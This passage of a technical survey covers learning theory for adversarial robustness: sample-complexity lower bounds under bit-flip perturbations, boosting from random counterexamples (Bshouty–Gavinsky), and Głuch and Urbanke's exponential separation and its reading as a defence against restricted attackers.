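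This error set is the least favourable for the adversary because, by the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, any other set of the same probability has at least as many inputs within 354 flips. The strings that satisfy conjunction A have about the same probability, but 59% of inputs are within ten flips of them, however large n is.

Diochnos and colleagues combine concentration with the usual argument about two similar targets. For a learner with m examples, they choose two functions in the class that differ with probability of order 1/m, and at most 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, no example falls where the functions differ, so for one of the two targets the learner's ordinary error is at least of order 1/m. An adversary can then raise the robust error to 99% with order √(n·ln m) flips. A learner that withstands ρ flips therefore needs at least 2^Ω(ρ²/n) examples, even if it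 is allowed a robust error of 90% and may fail 49% of the time. Here Ω hides a constant factor.

| Flips the learner must withstand | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| ρ, growing more slowly than n | 2^Ω(ρ²/n) |
| Any number up to √n times a power of log n | More than any polynomial in n |
| Every number that grows more slowly than n | 2^Ω(n) |

For conjunctions, Gourdeau's bound of 2^(κρ) is much stronger than the concentration bound, since ρ²/n is smaller than ρ. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 100, ρ²/n is 1, so the concentration bound is a constant, while 2^(1.7ρ) is about 10⁵¹. Diochnos and colleagues leave open the exact number of flips at which the sample size stops being polynomial. The results of Gourdeau and colleagues put it at order log n for monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution.

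The concentration argument covers many more cases, however, including half-spaces with Gaussian inputs or inputs uniform on a sphere, where perturbations are measured by distance instead of bit flips. For half-spaces through the origin, it rules out learning for at least half of all targets.

The same argument gives an impossibility result for an adversary that can delete a small fraction of the training data, such as 1/n¹⁰, before attacking at test time. The adversary removes the examples on which two similar functions differ. The remaining examples are all correctly labeled, but the learner can no longer tell the functions apart. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the adversary can delete the same fraction of any sample. With √n flips at test time (up to logarithmic factors), the adversary then brings the robust error close to 1.

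### Why the VC-rate theorems still hold

The 2026 theorems on robust learning at the VC rate cover every distribution and every perturbation map, including the one that allows ten flips. They do not contradict these lower bounds, because they use the perturbation-map definition, in which an attacked input keeps its original label.

Suppose the target is conjunction A, with n = 100 and ρ = 10. Under the perturbation-map definition, the correct answer is still 0 when the adversary changes a negative input so that it satisfies A. A itself therefore has a robust error of 59%, while the constant 0 has a robust error of one in a million. The problem is not realizable, so the theorems only guarantee that the learner comes close to the best conjunction. The AND of all 100 bits is good enough, because it almost never outputs 1, even under attack, so its robust error is also about one in a million.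 The elimination algorithm starts with this hypothesis before it sees any data. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the same hypothesis has a robust error of 59%.

In the realizable case, under the perturbation-map definition, the label of one input x determines the labels of all points in U(x). The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues relies on this. Gourdeau points out that a learner cannot make the same inference under exact-in-the-ball robustness, where a negative example does not determine the label of a point ten flips away.

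The two definitions coincide when perturbations never change the true label, which Diochnos and colleagues consider true of images and voice recordings when the perturbations are small enough. The VC rate then applies under both definitions. Their lower bounds cover only theoretical distributions that are provably concentrated, and they leave the sample complexity for practical distributions open. The need for exponentially many examples is therefore best established for problems where the adversary can change the true label and the classifier must predict the new one. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that correctness in an entire ball around each input may be too strong a requirement.

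### The adversary's budget as a number of digits

In the example with A and B, the learner has to distinguish functions that differ on about 2^(−2ρ) of all inputs. If the required ordinary error ε is about that small, the number of binary digits of accuracy, log₂(1/ε), is 2ρ. A cost proportional to 1/ε is then exponential in the number of flips, while a cost polynomial in log(1/ε) is polynomial in it:

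| ρ | 1/ε = 2^(2ρ) | log₂(1/ε) | log₂⁶(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶ | 20 | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
| 20 | 10¹² | 40 | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
| 50 | 10³⁰ | 100 | 10¹² |

At ρ = 50, even the sixth power of the logarithm is smaller than 1/ε by a factor of 10¹⁸.

A small ordinary error must also be sufficient for robustness. If the target is a monotone conjunction of 20 bits and the learner outputs a monotone conjunction, an ordinary error below 2⁻²¹ is enough, because every other monotone conjunction differs from the target on at least a 2⁻²¹ fraction of inputs.

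The accuracy an arbitrary classifier needs depends on where its errors lie, but a simple count gives a safe value. Under the uniform distribution, each misclassified string can cause robust errors only on inputs within ρ flips of it. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error times the number of such inputs, which is about 1.9 × 10¹³ for n = 100 and ρ = 10. In that case, an ordinary error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 51 binary digits of accuracy, guarantees a robust error of at most 1% for any class and any placement of the errors. In general, the number of digits needed is at most about ρ·log₂ n, plus the digits of the robust error. A learner that met the strict standard for ordinary error would therefore achieve robustness with resources polynomial in ρ and the size of the problem.

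Reaching this accuracy takes many random examples, even though the uniform distribution is fixed and known. For a fixed distribution and a finite class, the error eventually falls exponentially with the number of examples, but here it starts falling only once positive examples begin to appear, after about 2^(2ρ) draws.

Learning can take far fewer examples with other sources of data. If the learner may choose inputs and obtain their labels, it can identify any monotone conjunction of up to 100 bits with 100 queries. It starts from the string of all ones, which is always positive, and sets one bit at a time to 0. The label changes exactly when that bit belongs to the conjunction. With random examples, the same task takes up to 19 million examples for a 20-bit conjunction.

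However, the learner must be able to ask about inputs far from its sample. Gourdeau proves that if it may only ask for labels near its training examples, it still needs on the order of 2^ρ questions. Robust learning becomes possible for many classes under any distribution if the learner can ask a stronger kind of question, requesting a point that the hypothesis gets wrong within ρ flips of a training example.

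## Random counterexamples: tiny error in polynomial time

In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a hypothesis h and receives an input that h misclassifies, along with its correct label. In Angluin's original version, an adversary may choose this input. A random counterexample is drawn from the data distribution D restricted to the inputs that h misclassifies. Random counterexamples let a learner meet the strict standard for ordinary error.

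### Fourteen counterexamples instead of a million examples

Let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the target be the threshold at 0.5. The learner's first guess is a threshold at 0, which is wrong on every input below 0.5. The first counterexample is therefore a uniformly random point in that range, say 0.31. The learner moves its threshold there and is now wrong only between 0.31 and 0.5. Each further counterexample is uniformly random in the remaining error interval, so it halves the error on average.

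Reaching an error of 10⁻⁶ takes 14 random counterexamples on average, and 23 are enough with 99% probability. Exact halving would take 19. Random counterexamples are faster on average because a draw very close to the target saves many steps, while an unlucky draw wastes only one. Each further reduction by a factor of a million takes about 14 more counterexamples. A learner given random examples instead of counterexamples needs about a million to reach the same error, since one of them has to fall that close to the target.

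The same calculation works for any continuous distribution D if we measure the distance between two thresholds by the probability of the interval between them. The learner doesn't need to know D. But the counterexamples have to be drawn at random. If an adversary chose them, it could always return a point just past the current threshold, and the error would hardly fall.

Counterexamples also make the classical lower-bound examples easy. Choosing between two hypotheses that differ on a region of probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ took nearly two million random examples, but one equivalence query is enough. The learner proposes the first hypothesis. If it receives a counterexample, the target is the second, and otherwise the first is correct.

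### Almost exact learning

Thresholds are easy to correct because the learner can move its threshold to the counterexample. For other classes, the learner can fit a new hypothesis to the counterexamples, but it also needs a rule for which inputs should use the new hypothesis instead of the old one. Bshouty and Gavinsky found a general solution in 2002.

They work in the "probably almost exact" model, which Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon introduced in *Exploring Learnability Between Exact and PAC* (2002). The learner receives random counterexamples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with negligible error, meaning error that eventually falls below 1/s^k for every fixed k as the problem size s grows. The learner must run in time polynomial in s and log(1/δ), where each query counts as a single step.

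Bshouty and Gavinsky prove that every class PAC-learnable in polynomial time is also learnable in this model. The converse was already known, so the same classes are learnable in polynomial time in both models, but random counterexamples let the learner reach a lower error.

However, *PExact = Exact Learning*, by Owshanko and Gavinsky, shows that if the learner must reach zero error under every distribution, random counterexamples are no more useful for polynomial-time learning than counterexamples chosen by an adversary. The proof puts the inputs in a list and makes each one much rarer than the one before, by a factor of 4,002 for a learner that takes 100 steps. A random counterexample is then almost always the first input in the list that the hypothesis gets wrong, so whoever chooses the order of the list largely controls which counterexamples the learner gets. Under this distribution,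 a learner allowed an error of 10⁻³⁰ can ignore every input after the ninth.

### Three hypotheses and a vote

The first construction resembles Schapire's boosting algorithm. Suppose the learner has a method that reaches an error of 1% and uses it to obtain a hypothesis h₁. It then trains a second hypothesis, h₂, on inputs of which h₁ gets half wrong and half right. The inputs that h₁ gets wrong are counterexamples to h₁, and the ones it gets right are counterexamples to the hypothesis that flips every answer of h₁.

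A PAC learner works for every distribution, including this mixture. Suppose it outputs an h₂ with 0.5% error on the mixture. Then h₂ is wrong on at most 1% of the inputs that h₁ gets wrong and at most 1% of those that h₁ gets right. Both hypotheses are wrong on at most 1% of 1% of all inputs, or 0.01%, and they disagree on at most 2%.

The learner then trains a third hypothesis, g, to decide between h₁ and h₂ when they disagree. It uses the original method but trains only on inputs where the two disagree, so g is wrong on at most 1% of those inputs. These mistakes add at most 0.02% to the error of the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and g. The vote's total error is therefore at most 0.03%, down from 1%.

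Training g requires random counterexamples from the region where h₁ and h₂ disagree, but a query can return one from anywhere in the domain. Bshouty and Gavinsky's learner therefore submits the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and the current g, and discards any answer on which h₁ and h₂ agree. Where they disagree, the majority vote equals g's prediction, so the remaining answers are random counterexamples to g from that region.

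Because the learner might have to discard many answers, it stops after discarding c in a row, for a suitable constant c, and keeps the current g. A long run of discarded answers means that most of the vote's errors lie where h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, and that region is so small that the vote is almost certainly accurate enough already.

In general, let η be the error of h₁ and let μ be a number below 1/8, with η below μ/4. If the PAC learner reaches an error of μ²/2 on the mixture, the vote has an error of at most μη. The proof adds up the errors as follows:

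2ημ² + 2η(η + μ²) = 2η² + 4ημ² ≤ μη.

The first term bounds the inputs on which h₁ and h₂ are both wrong. The second bounds the mistakes of g, which has an error of η on a region of probability at most 2(η + μ²). (These estimates are slightly cruder than those in the example.)

The learner then repeats the procedure, using the three-way vote as its new method for producing h₁ and g. Bshouty and Gavinsky set μ = 1/(5s). A round then divides the error by 5s, but also makes the method less reliable. The majority vote of nine runs described earlier restores reliability but multiplies the error by five, so overall a round divides the error by s. After about log₂ s rounds, the error is at most s^(−log₂ s), which is smaller than every inverse polynomial. For s = 1,024, this bound is about 10⁻³⁰.

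Each round multiplies the running time by a constant, because the new method calls the old one a constant number of times. Over log₂ s rounds these constants multiply to a power of s, so the total is polynomial, but the power is large. If the PAC learner takes s³ steps, the constants in the proof give a total of roughly s¹⁰. For s = 1,024 that is also about 10³⁰, so the bound is no better than a running time of 1/ε. It is better for larger s, since s¹⁰ grows more slowly than s^(log₂ s).

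The learner could continue for more rounds, but k rounds divide the error by s^k and multiply the time by the k-th power of a constant. For a fixed problem, the time therefore grows as a power of 1/ε, so this construction doesn't meet the strict standard for arbitrarily small ε.

### A branching program that halves the error

The second construction does meet it. It adapts the boosting algorithm from *Boosting Using Branching Programs* (Mansour and McAllester, 2000). A branching program resembles a decision tree. An input starts at the root, a yes-or-no test at each node sends it along one of two edges, and the leaf it reaches gives the label. Unlike in a tree, paths that separate can meet again at a later node, which can make the program exponentially smaller than the corresponding tree. For an error of ε, the program needs on the order of log(1/ε) layers with log(1/ε) nodes each, or log²(1/ε)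 nodes in total.

The algorithm builds the program one layer at a time. Let S be the set of inputs that reach a given node. The algorithm chooses the node's test by running the PAC learner on a sample from S that is half positive and half negative. It estimates q, the share of positive inputs in S, to decide where the edges lead. With random examples, both steps become slow deep in the program, where inputs in S may be very rare and one of the two labels may be rarer still.

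Bshouty and Gavinsky avoid this by working in stages that each halve the error. At the start of a stage, the learner has a hypothesis H with error at most η. To get a negative example from S, it submits a hypothesis that outputs 1 on S and agrees with H elsewhere. This hypothesis is wrong on every negative input in S. Outside S, it is wrong only where H is wrong, which has probability at most η. If the negative inputs in S have total probability p, the learner therefore receives one after at most 1 + η/p queries on average. For a positive example, it submits a hypothesis that outputs 0 on S instead.

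This method is slow when p is much smaller than η, but the learner can then ignore those inputs. If p is below η/(4t), where t is the number of nodes in the program, the learner turns the node into a leaf with label 1. Even if this happens at all t nodes, the leaves add at most η/4 to the error. The last layer adds at most another η/4, so the finished program has an error of at most η/2.

For η = 10⁻⁶ and t = 400, the cut-off η/(4t) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At this cut-off, the learner needs about 1,600 queries on average to get one example of the rarer label, compared with 1.6 billion draws if it used random examples.

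To estimate q, Bshouty and Gavinsky let the learner submit a randomized hypothesis, which may toss a coin each time it classifies an input. On S, the hypothesis outputs 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Elsewhere it agrees with H. Among the counterexamples from S, the ratio of positive to negative ones is then

q(1 − r) : (1 − q)r.

The two sides are equal exactly when r = q. The learner adjusts r by binary search until positive and negative counterexamples are about equally frequent, and uses that r as its estimate of q. If one input in a thousand is positive, the search ends near r = 0.001.

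### How many counterexamples

The number of counterexamples follows from multiplying these steps. There are log(1/ε) stages, and each builds log²(1/ε) nodes. For each node, the PAC learner needs w examples, where w is the cost of learning to a constant error, and each of these may take on the order of log²(1/ε) queries. The product is w·log⁵(1/ε). Estimating q takes on the order of log²(1/ε) queries for each of up to log(1/ε) steps of the binary search, which adds log⁶(1/ε) over all nodes and stages. Up to constants, the learner therefore needs

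max( log⁶(1/ε), w·log⁵(1/ε) )

counterexamples. Bshouty and Gavinsky state the result in reverse: after M mistakes, the error is 2^(−min(M^(1/6), (M/w)^(1/5))). Setting this equal to ε and solving for M gives the same formula. Their count leaves out δ, and they only sketch the proofs for the balanced sampling and for the estimate of q.

With errors this small, the learner can sometimes identify the target exactly. Under the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, a hypothesis that is wrong on even one string has an error of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so an error below 2⁻ⁿ must be zero. On the order of n⁵·max(n, w) counterexamples are enough to reach this point. For n = w = 100, that is 10¹², compared with about 10³⁰ strings. The resulting classifier is also perfectly robust in the exact-in-the-ball sense, however many bits the adversary flips.

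A learner with more computing time can manage with far fewer counterexamples. Bshouty and Gavinsky compare their result with earlier work by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, in which a learner predicts the labels of random inputs one by one. Each wrong prediction amounts to a random counterexample to the current hypothesis. For VC dimension d = 10, leaving out constants and δ, the numbers are roughly as follows:

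| Method | Formula | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | d/ε | 10⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Counterexamples, polynomial time | max(log⁶(1/ε), d·log⁵(1/ε)) | 6 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Counterexamples, exponential time | d·log²(1/ε) | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Counterexamples, doubly exponential time | d·log(1/ε) | 200 | 400 |

Here "exponential" means exponential in the number of counterexamples. The second and third rows assume that the learner can find a hypothesis in the class that fits a given sample. The polynomial-time method is worth using only at errors smaller than 10⁻⁶.

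The second row also bears on a later claim by Głuch and Urbanke. In *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, they write that applying Bshouty and Gavinsky's technique directly to their setting gives no better than d/ε. This fairly describes the three-way vote, but the branching-program construction already has a bound polynomial in log(1/ε).

Bshouty and Gavinsky's open problems include finding a more efficient booster and determining whether deterministic hypotheses are enough to reach such small errors. Bshouty's later paper, *A Booster for the PAExact Model*, has a simpler algorithm and an improved error factor, according to Owshanko and Gavinsky.

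If the class is finite and the learner knows D, the number of counterexamples need not depend on ε. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner can find the target exactly with at most 2L + 1 queries on average. Here L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing inputs one by one can force on the best learner. For thresholds with a million possible positions, L is 19, so the bound is 39 queries.

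Their learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all counterexamples so far. A counterexample x splits the list into hypotheses that output 0 on x and hypotheses that output 1. If the list has Littlestone dimension L, the two parts cannot both have dimension L, because an adversary could then force L + 1 mistakes, one on x and L afterwards. When counterexamples are random, the learner proposes the hypothesis h that is most likely, for a random x from D, to belong to a part with dimension L. The counterexample to h then leaves a list of lower dimension at least half of the time.

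The learner is hard to run efficiently because it has to compute the Littlestone dimension of many sublists, and the class may contain exponentially many hypotheses. Bshouty and Gavinsky's learner needs more counterexamples, but it runs in polynomial time and works for infinite classes and unknown distributions.

### Who pays for the counterexamples

All these figures count a counterexample as one step and leave out the work of finding it. Braverman and colleagues point out that a random counterexample is the same as the first input that the hypothesis gets wrong in a stream of independent draws from D. If the hypothesis has error η, finding that input takes 1/η draws on average. At η = 10⁻¹², that means labelling an average of a trillion inputs to find one counterexample.

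In the threshold example, the search ends when a draw lands less than 10⁻⁶ below the target. Each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of this, so the 14 counterexamples come from an average of a million random examples, as many as an ordinary learner needs. The 14 are the draws that landed below the target and closer to it than any earlier draw below it, and the learner would have ignored the rest.

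The same thing happens with a monotone conjunction of 20 out of 100 bits under the uniform distribution. The elimination algorithm has to remove the 80 unneeded bits. A random counterexample satisfies the target but has a 0 in about half of the unneeded bits that remain, and the algorithm removes those, so about seven counterexamples are enough on average. But only one random input in a million satisfies the target, so finding those seven takes about eight million draws.

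A learner that has only random examples can do this search too, which proves the easier direction of the equivalence. It replaces each of the Q queries with a batch of about ln(Q/δ)/ε labelled examples and looks for one that its hypothesis gets wrong. If the batch contains none, the hypothesis almost certainly has an error of at most ε, and the learner can stop. The total is at most Q·ln(Q/δ)/ε examples, which satisfies the ordinary standard of efficiency but brings back the factor 1/ε.

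The factor 1/ε therefore moves from the learner's work to the work of finding counterexamples. Whether this helps depends on who supplies them. A supplier who knows the target threshold can pick a random point between it and the learner's threshold without any search, at least when D is uniform. One with a large stock of labelled data can run the hypothesis on all of it and pass on only the errors, which saves work if training takes much more computation than checking.

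Users of a deployed system can also supply counterexamples. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a language model whose developers revise it after users flag bad responses. A system that handles a billion inputs a day with an error rate of 10⁻⁶ makes about 1,000 errors daily. At 10⁻¹², it makes one about every three years, and a user still has to notice it. Counterexamples therefore become scarce at the very small error rates where the learner needs them most.

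Both constructions also submit deliberately wrong hypotheses, such as the opposite of h₁ or one that outputs 1 on all of S. These classifiers don't need to be deployed, because if a hypothesis is often wrong, a few random labelled examples will contain a counterexample. Queries need many examples only when the hypothesis is already nearly perfect.

An attacker looking for inputs that fool the classifier does some of this searching for the learner. But the guarantees above require counterexamples drawn at random from D, and an attacker has no particular reason to choose them that way.

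## An exponential separation and its reading as a defence

In 2021, Głuch and Urbanke asked what follows if an attacker does supply random counterexamples. They proved that for every class of VC dimension d, every distribution D and every ε below 1/32, a learner can reach an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

O( (d + log(1/δ))·log⁹(1/ε) )

random counterexamples. The class may be infinite and the learner doesn't need to know D. With random examples, the worst distributions require a number proportional to d/ε, so the gap between the two is exponential in log(1/ε). As before, the count leaves out the work of finding each counterexample.

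### The step that would halve the error

Suppose the learner has a hypothesis h with error η. It submits h repeatedly and collects a number of counterexamples proportional to d. These are a random sample from the region where h is wrong, so by ordinary PAC theory any h′ in the class that fits them is wrong on at most half of that region. A classifier that used h′ where h is wrong, and h everywhere else, would have an error of at most η/2. Twenty such steps would bring the error below 10⁻⁶, and reaching error ε would take on the order of d·log(1/ε) counterexamples in total.

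The learner cannot build this classifier because it doesn't have the set of inputs where h is wrong. If it did, it could flip h's answers on those inputs and have no errors left.

It also can't just switch to h′. Let D be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let the target be the threshold at 0.5, and let h be the threshold at 0.3. Then h is wrong between 0.3 and 0.5, where the correct label is 0, so every counterexample has label 0. The threshold at 1 fits all of them, but it is wrong on every input from 0.5 upwards, which h classified correctly. A learner designed for thresholds would avoid this choice, but a method for arbitrary classes must work with any hypothesis that fits the sample.

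Bshouty and Gavinsky dealt with this in 2002 by training further hypotheses to select which earlier one to trust. Głuch and Urbanke instead use a single long vote and protect the correct answers with extra queries.

### A vote with a ceiling

Write the labels as +1 and −1. The first classifier gives each input a score of +1 or −1, and each later classifier adds 2 or subtracts 2, depending on its label for that input. The sign of the score is the learner's answer. Scores are always odd, so there are no ties. The learner also clips every score to the range from −B to B, where

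B = 2⌈log₂(1/ε′)⌉ + 1 and ε′ = ε / (10⁵·log₂⁴(1/ε)).

For ε = 10⁻⁶, B is 109.

Clipping limits how far the vote on an input can lean towards the wrong answer. In an ordinary majority vote, some inputs could collect wrong votes for thousands of rounds and then need thousands of right votes to correct them. With clipping and B = 109, 55 right votes in a row are enough to correct any input.

In each round, the learner first submits the current vote and collects m counterexamples to it. With high probability, a new classifier that fits them is right on at least 15/16 of the inputs that the vote gets wrong.

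The learner then collects examples that the vote classifies correctly. For each odd number v from 1 to B, it submits a spoiled copy of the vote, with the answers flipped wherever the score is v or −v. Inputs that the vote classified correctly by a margin of v are errors of the spoiled copy, so they appear among its counterexamples. The new classifier must fit these too, which keeps it right on at least 15/16 of such inputs. For ε = 10⁻⁶ there are 55 spoiled copies, so the learner submits 56 different classifiers per round.

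In the threshold example, every score after the first round is +1 or −1, so the spoiled copy for v = 1 is h with all its answers flipped. Its counterexamples are random inputs below 0.3, labelled 0, and random inputs above 0.5, labelled 1. The threshold at 1 no longer fits the sample, and with enough examples the new threshold must be close to 0.5.

A spoiled copy is also wrong on some inputs that the vote gets wrong, so not every counterexample is useful. If the group of inputs that the vote classifies correctly with margin v has probability P, and the vote has error R, then at least a fraction P/(P + R) of the answers come from that group. Głuch and Urbanke take m of order d·B⁴, which is large enough to protect every group with P at least R/B⁴. Smaller groups are not protected, but their total probability is at most R/B³, so they add little to the error in any one round.

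### Where the powers of the logarithm come from

The proof adds up a weight for every input. An input that the vote gets wrong counts in full, and one that it gets right by a margin of v counts for 2^(−v). The total weight W is therefore at least the error.

Consider a protected group at margin v. In each round, at least 15/16 of it moves two steps further to the correct side, which divides its weight by 4. At most 1/16 moves two steps the other way, which multiplies its weight by at most 4. The group's weight therefore changes by a factor of at most

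(15/16)·(1/4) + (1/16)·4 ≈ 0.48.

Misclassified inputs keep their full weight until they cross to the correct side, which can take many rounds, but at least 15/16 of them move towards it in each round. Głuch and Urbanke show that the average margin by which the vote is wrong therefore falls by at least 1 per round, except in rounds when a noticeable share of inputs crosses from one side to the other. This margin is never above B, so such a round must occur at least once in every B rounds.

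A crossing round multiplies W by about 1 − 1/(9B). This holds even if the inputs cross in the wrong direction, because at least fifteen times as many inputs with the same margin move further to the correct side. Bringing W down to ε takes on the order of B·log(1/ε) such reductions, and each takes up to B rounds, so on the order of B³ rounds are enough.

Since B is proportional to log(1/ε) for small ε, the powers add up as follows:

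| Part of the algorithm | Power of log(1/ε) |
|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 |
| Different classifiers submitted per round | 1 |
| Counterexamples per classifier, for each unit of d | 4 |
| Allowance for a small log log(1/ε) term | 1 |

The proof gives (d + log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))·log⁸(1/ε), and the bound with the ninth power is slightly larger but simpler to write. Głuch and Urbanke preferred a simple algorithm and a clear proof to a small exponent.

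For ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, B³ is about 1.3 million and B⁴ about 140 million. If we ignore δ and set every hidden constant to 1, the algorithm would use about 4 × 10¹⁷ counterexamples.

### When the bound beats random examples

If constants are ignored, the factor d cancels from the comparison with random examples, and the algorithm does better only when log₂⁹(1/ε) is smaller than 1/ε. This requires ε to be below about 2⁻⁵¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A system that handles a billion inputs a day at that error rate would make a mistake less than once in 6,000 years. With the algorithm's actual value of B, which is more than twice log₂(1/ε), the threshold for d = 10 falls to about 10⁻¹⁹.

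For d = 10, leaving out constants and δ:

| ε | Random examples, d/ε | Bshouty and Gavinsky, 2002 | Głuch and Urbanke, 2021 | Conjecture, d·log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹² | 200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 400 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 600 |

The last column gives the number Głuch and Urbanke believe is correct, O(d·log(1/ε)), the same as for the ideal halving step. They expect a better analysis of their algorithm to lower the exponent, but they expect that getting below d·log²(1/ε) would take a new algorithm.

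Thresholds fit the conjecture, since each reduction of the error by a factor of a million takes about 14 random counterexamples. The doubly exponential-time learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth also has a bound of the conjectured form, but this older result does not directly prove the conjecture. That learner predicts labels one by one, so it also sees inputs it labels correctly, and these don't count as mistakes. A learner with equivalence queries receives only counterexamples and has to use queries to find out what it gets right.

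Later work mostly measures a class by its Littlestone dimension L instead. In this work the learner usually has to find the target exactly, which can be impossible within a fixed number of queries. Braverman and colleagues describe a class in which each hypothesis outputs 1 at a single natural number, while D gives the number n probability 2^(−n). L is 1, but their learner may only propose members of the class. If the target's number is very large, the counterexample to each proposal is almost always the proposal's own number, so the learner finds out only that the guess was wrong. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) avoids this by also drawing the target at random. For countable classes, the expected number of queries is then nearly linear in L, plus the logarithm of a tolerance parameter.

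These bounds don't settle the conjecture, because L can be infinite when d is 1, as it is for thresholds on the real line. To cover such classes, Braverman and colleagues suggest counting the queries made until the next counterexample would take about n random draws to find, at which point the error is about 1/n. When L is finite, their theorem bounds this count by O(L) for every n. In April 2026 they listed how large it can be when L is infinite as a direction for future research. With n = 1/ε, this is close to the question that Głuch and Urbanke left open.

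### What the 2002 paper had already achieved

Głuch and Urbanke write that applying Bshouty and Gavinsky's technique directly needs at least on the order of d/ε queries, and that no simple modification would reduce this to a number polylogarithmic in 1/ε. This fits Bshouty and Gavinsky's three-way vote but not the branching program in the same paper.

In their list of open problems, Bshouty and Gavinsky state the branching program's bound with the VC dimension d in place of w, the resources needed to learn to a constant error. At ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this bound is about 80,000 times smaller than the 2021 bound, so the exponential gap between random examples and random counterexamples was already present in 2002.

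Głuch and Urbanke's 2021 result still adds a full proof and a bound that includes δ, since Bshouty and Gavinsky only sketch two of the main steps and leave δ out of the count. The 2021 learner also submits only ordinary fixed functions as classifiers, whereas the 2002 learner submits randomized hypotheses.

Bshouty and Gavinsky asked whether deterministic hypotheses are enough to reach exponentially small error in polynomial time. The 2021 algorithm appears to show that they are, at least for classes where the learner can quickly find a hypothesis that fits a sample, since its other steps are simple counting and voting. Głuch and Urbanke present their theorem as a result about the number of queries and don't draw this conclusion.

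They do point out that the algorithm can work without VC theory. It uses the class only to get a new classifier with an error of at most 1/16 on certain distributions, so any training method that achieves this would work. If the method needs Q examples to reach that error, the learner needs Q·polylog(1/ε) counterexamples. This is an improvement whenever the number of examples the method would need to reach error ε on its own grows faster than a power of log(1/ε). That is plausible for a method that learns from random examples, since a classifier with error ε is wrong on only a fraction ε of them.

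### An attacker in place of the oracle

To apply the theorem to attacks, Głuch and Urbanke define a game between a learner and an attacker. In each round, the learner shows the attacker a classifier f. The attacker may draw one random labelled example x and alter it as much as it likes, and it then sends back an input x′. Głuch and Urbanke call the attacker a restricted adversary for f if the inputs it returns follow exactly the distribution of random counterexamples to f.

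Goldwasser and others had already gone beyond small perturbations in 2020 with a defence that works against arbitrary test inputs, but its learner may refuse to answer and receives the test inputs before it computes the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke instead keep an ordinary learner and restrict the attacker.

The corollary covers every attacker whose replies don't depend on earlier rounds. With probability at least 2/3, at least one of two things happens:

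- After O(d·polylog(1/ε)) rounds, the learner outputs a classifier with error at most ε.
- At some point the learner showed a classifier f for which the attacker was not a restricted adversary.

In the proof, the learner runs the algorithm described above and uses the attacker's replies as counterexamples. If the attacker is a restricted adversary for every classifier it sees, the theorem applies. Otherwise, the second case holds by definition.

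A restricted adversary has only one random example per round, so it is not obvious that one can exist. When f has an error of 10⁻⁶, finding a mistake among random examples would take about a million draws, so the attacker has to turn its one example into a mistake. In the first version of the paper, Głuch and Urbanke give an example with data on high-dimensional spheres, taken from Gilmer and others. The classifier's mistakes form a spherical cap, which has a tiny probability but lies close to a large share of all data points. If an attacker moves each x to a nearby mistake, the resulting points are spread almost evenly over the cap, so the attacker comes close to being a restricted adversary for this classifier.

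### Defence by hardness of learning

The corollary becomes a defence if we assume that the attacker is a poor learner. Suppose an attacker could produce true random counterexamples to every classifier the learner shows, using one random example per round. The attacker could then run the learner's algorithm, answer its own queries, and reach error ε from only O(d·polylog(1/ε)) examples. An attacker that can't learn this well therefore can't be a restricted adversary for every one of the classifiers, and must fail on at least one. Głuch and Urbanke compare this to cryptography, which bases security on the hardness of certain problems.

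They argue that some limit on the attacker is probably unavoidable. An attacker with a nearly perfect classifier g can compare it with f, and almost all of f's mistakes lie in the region where the two disagree. The attacker can then move each test input to the most similar point in that region. If most inputs have such a point nearby, f has no defence.

The assumption about the attacker holds only in a narrow range of cases. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the theorem's bound allows about 5 × 10¹² rounds, and the attacker draws an example in each. By the VC rate, about 10⁷ examples are enough to reach this error. An attacker that can fit hypotheses to samples, as the learner must in every round, could therefore learn long before the game ends. With the 2021 bound, a shortage of examples can limit the attacker only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

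The proof of the corollary doesn't depend on how the learner works, so one could also use the 2002 learner. For d = 10, the limit would then be between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, but the attacker would have to respond to randomized classifiers.

Even at such small errors, whether the assumption holds depends on the distribution D. The rate d/ε is the worst case over all distributions, and an attacker may learn much faster on the one it faces. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge this and add that VC theory often describes practical distributions poorly.

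### What the corollary leaves unprotected

In the second case, the corollary doesn't identify the classifier for which the attacker failed. The number of different classifiers is polylogarithmic in 1/ε, but for ε = 10⁻⁶ it is above 70 million with all constants set to 1. Only one in 56 is an actual vote. The rest are spoiled copies, which nobody would want to deploy, and the attacker's only failure may have been on one of those.

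An attacker can also fail to be a restricted adversary even though all its attacks succeed. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits misreads some 3s and some 8s, and the attacker returns only misread 3s. Its attacks all succeed, but its replies don't follow the distribution of random counterexamples, which would include the 8s, so the second case of the corollary holds. It would also hold for an attacker that returned the same mistake every time, or one whose distribution was off by one part in a trillion.

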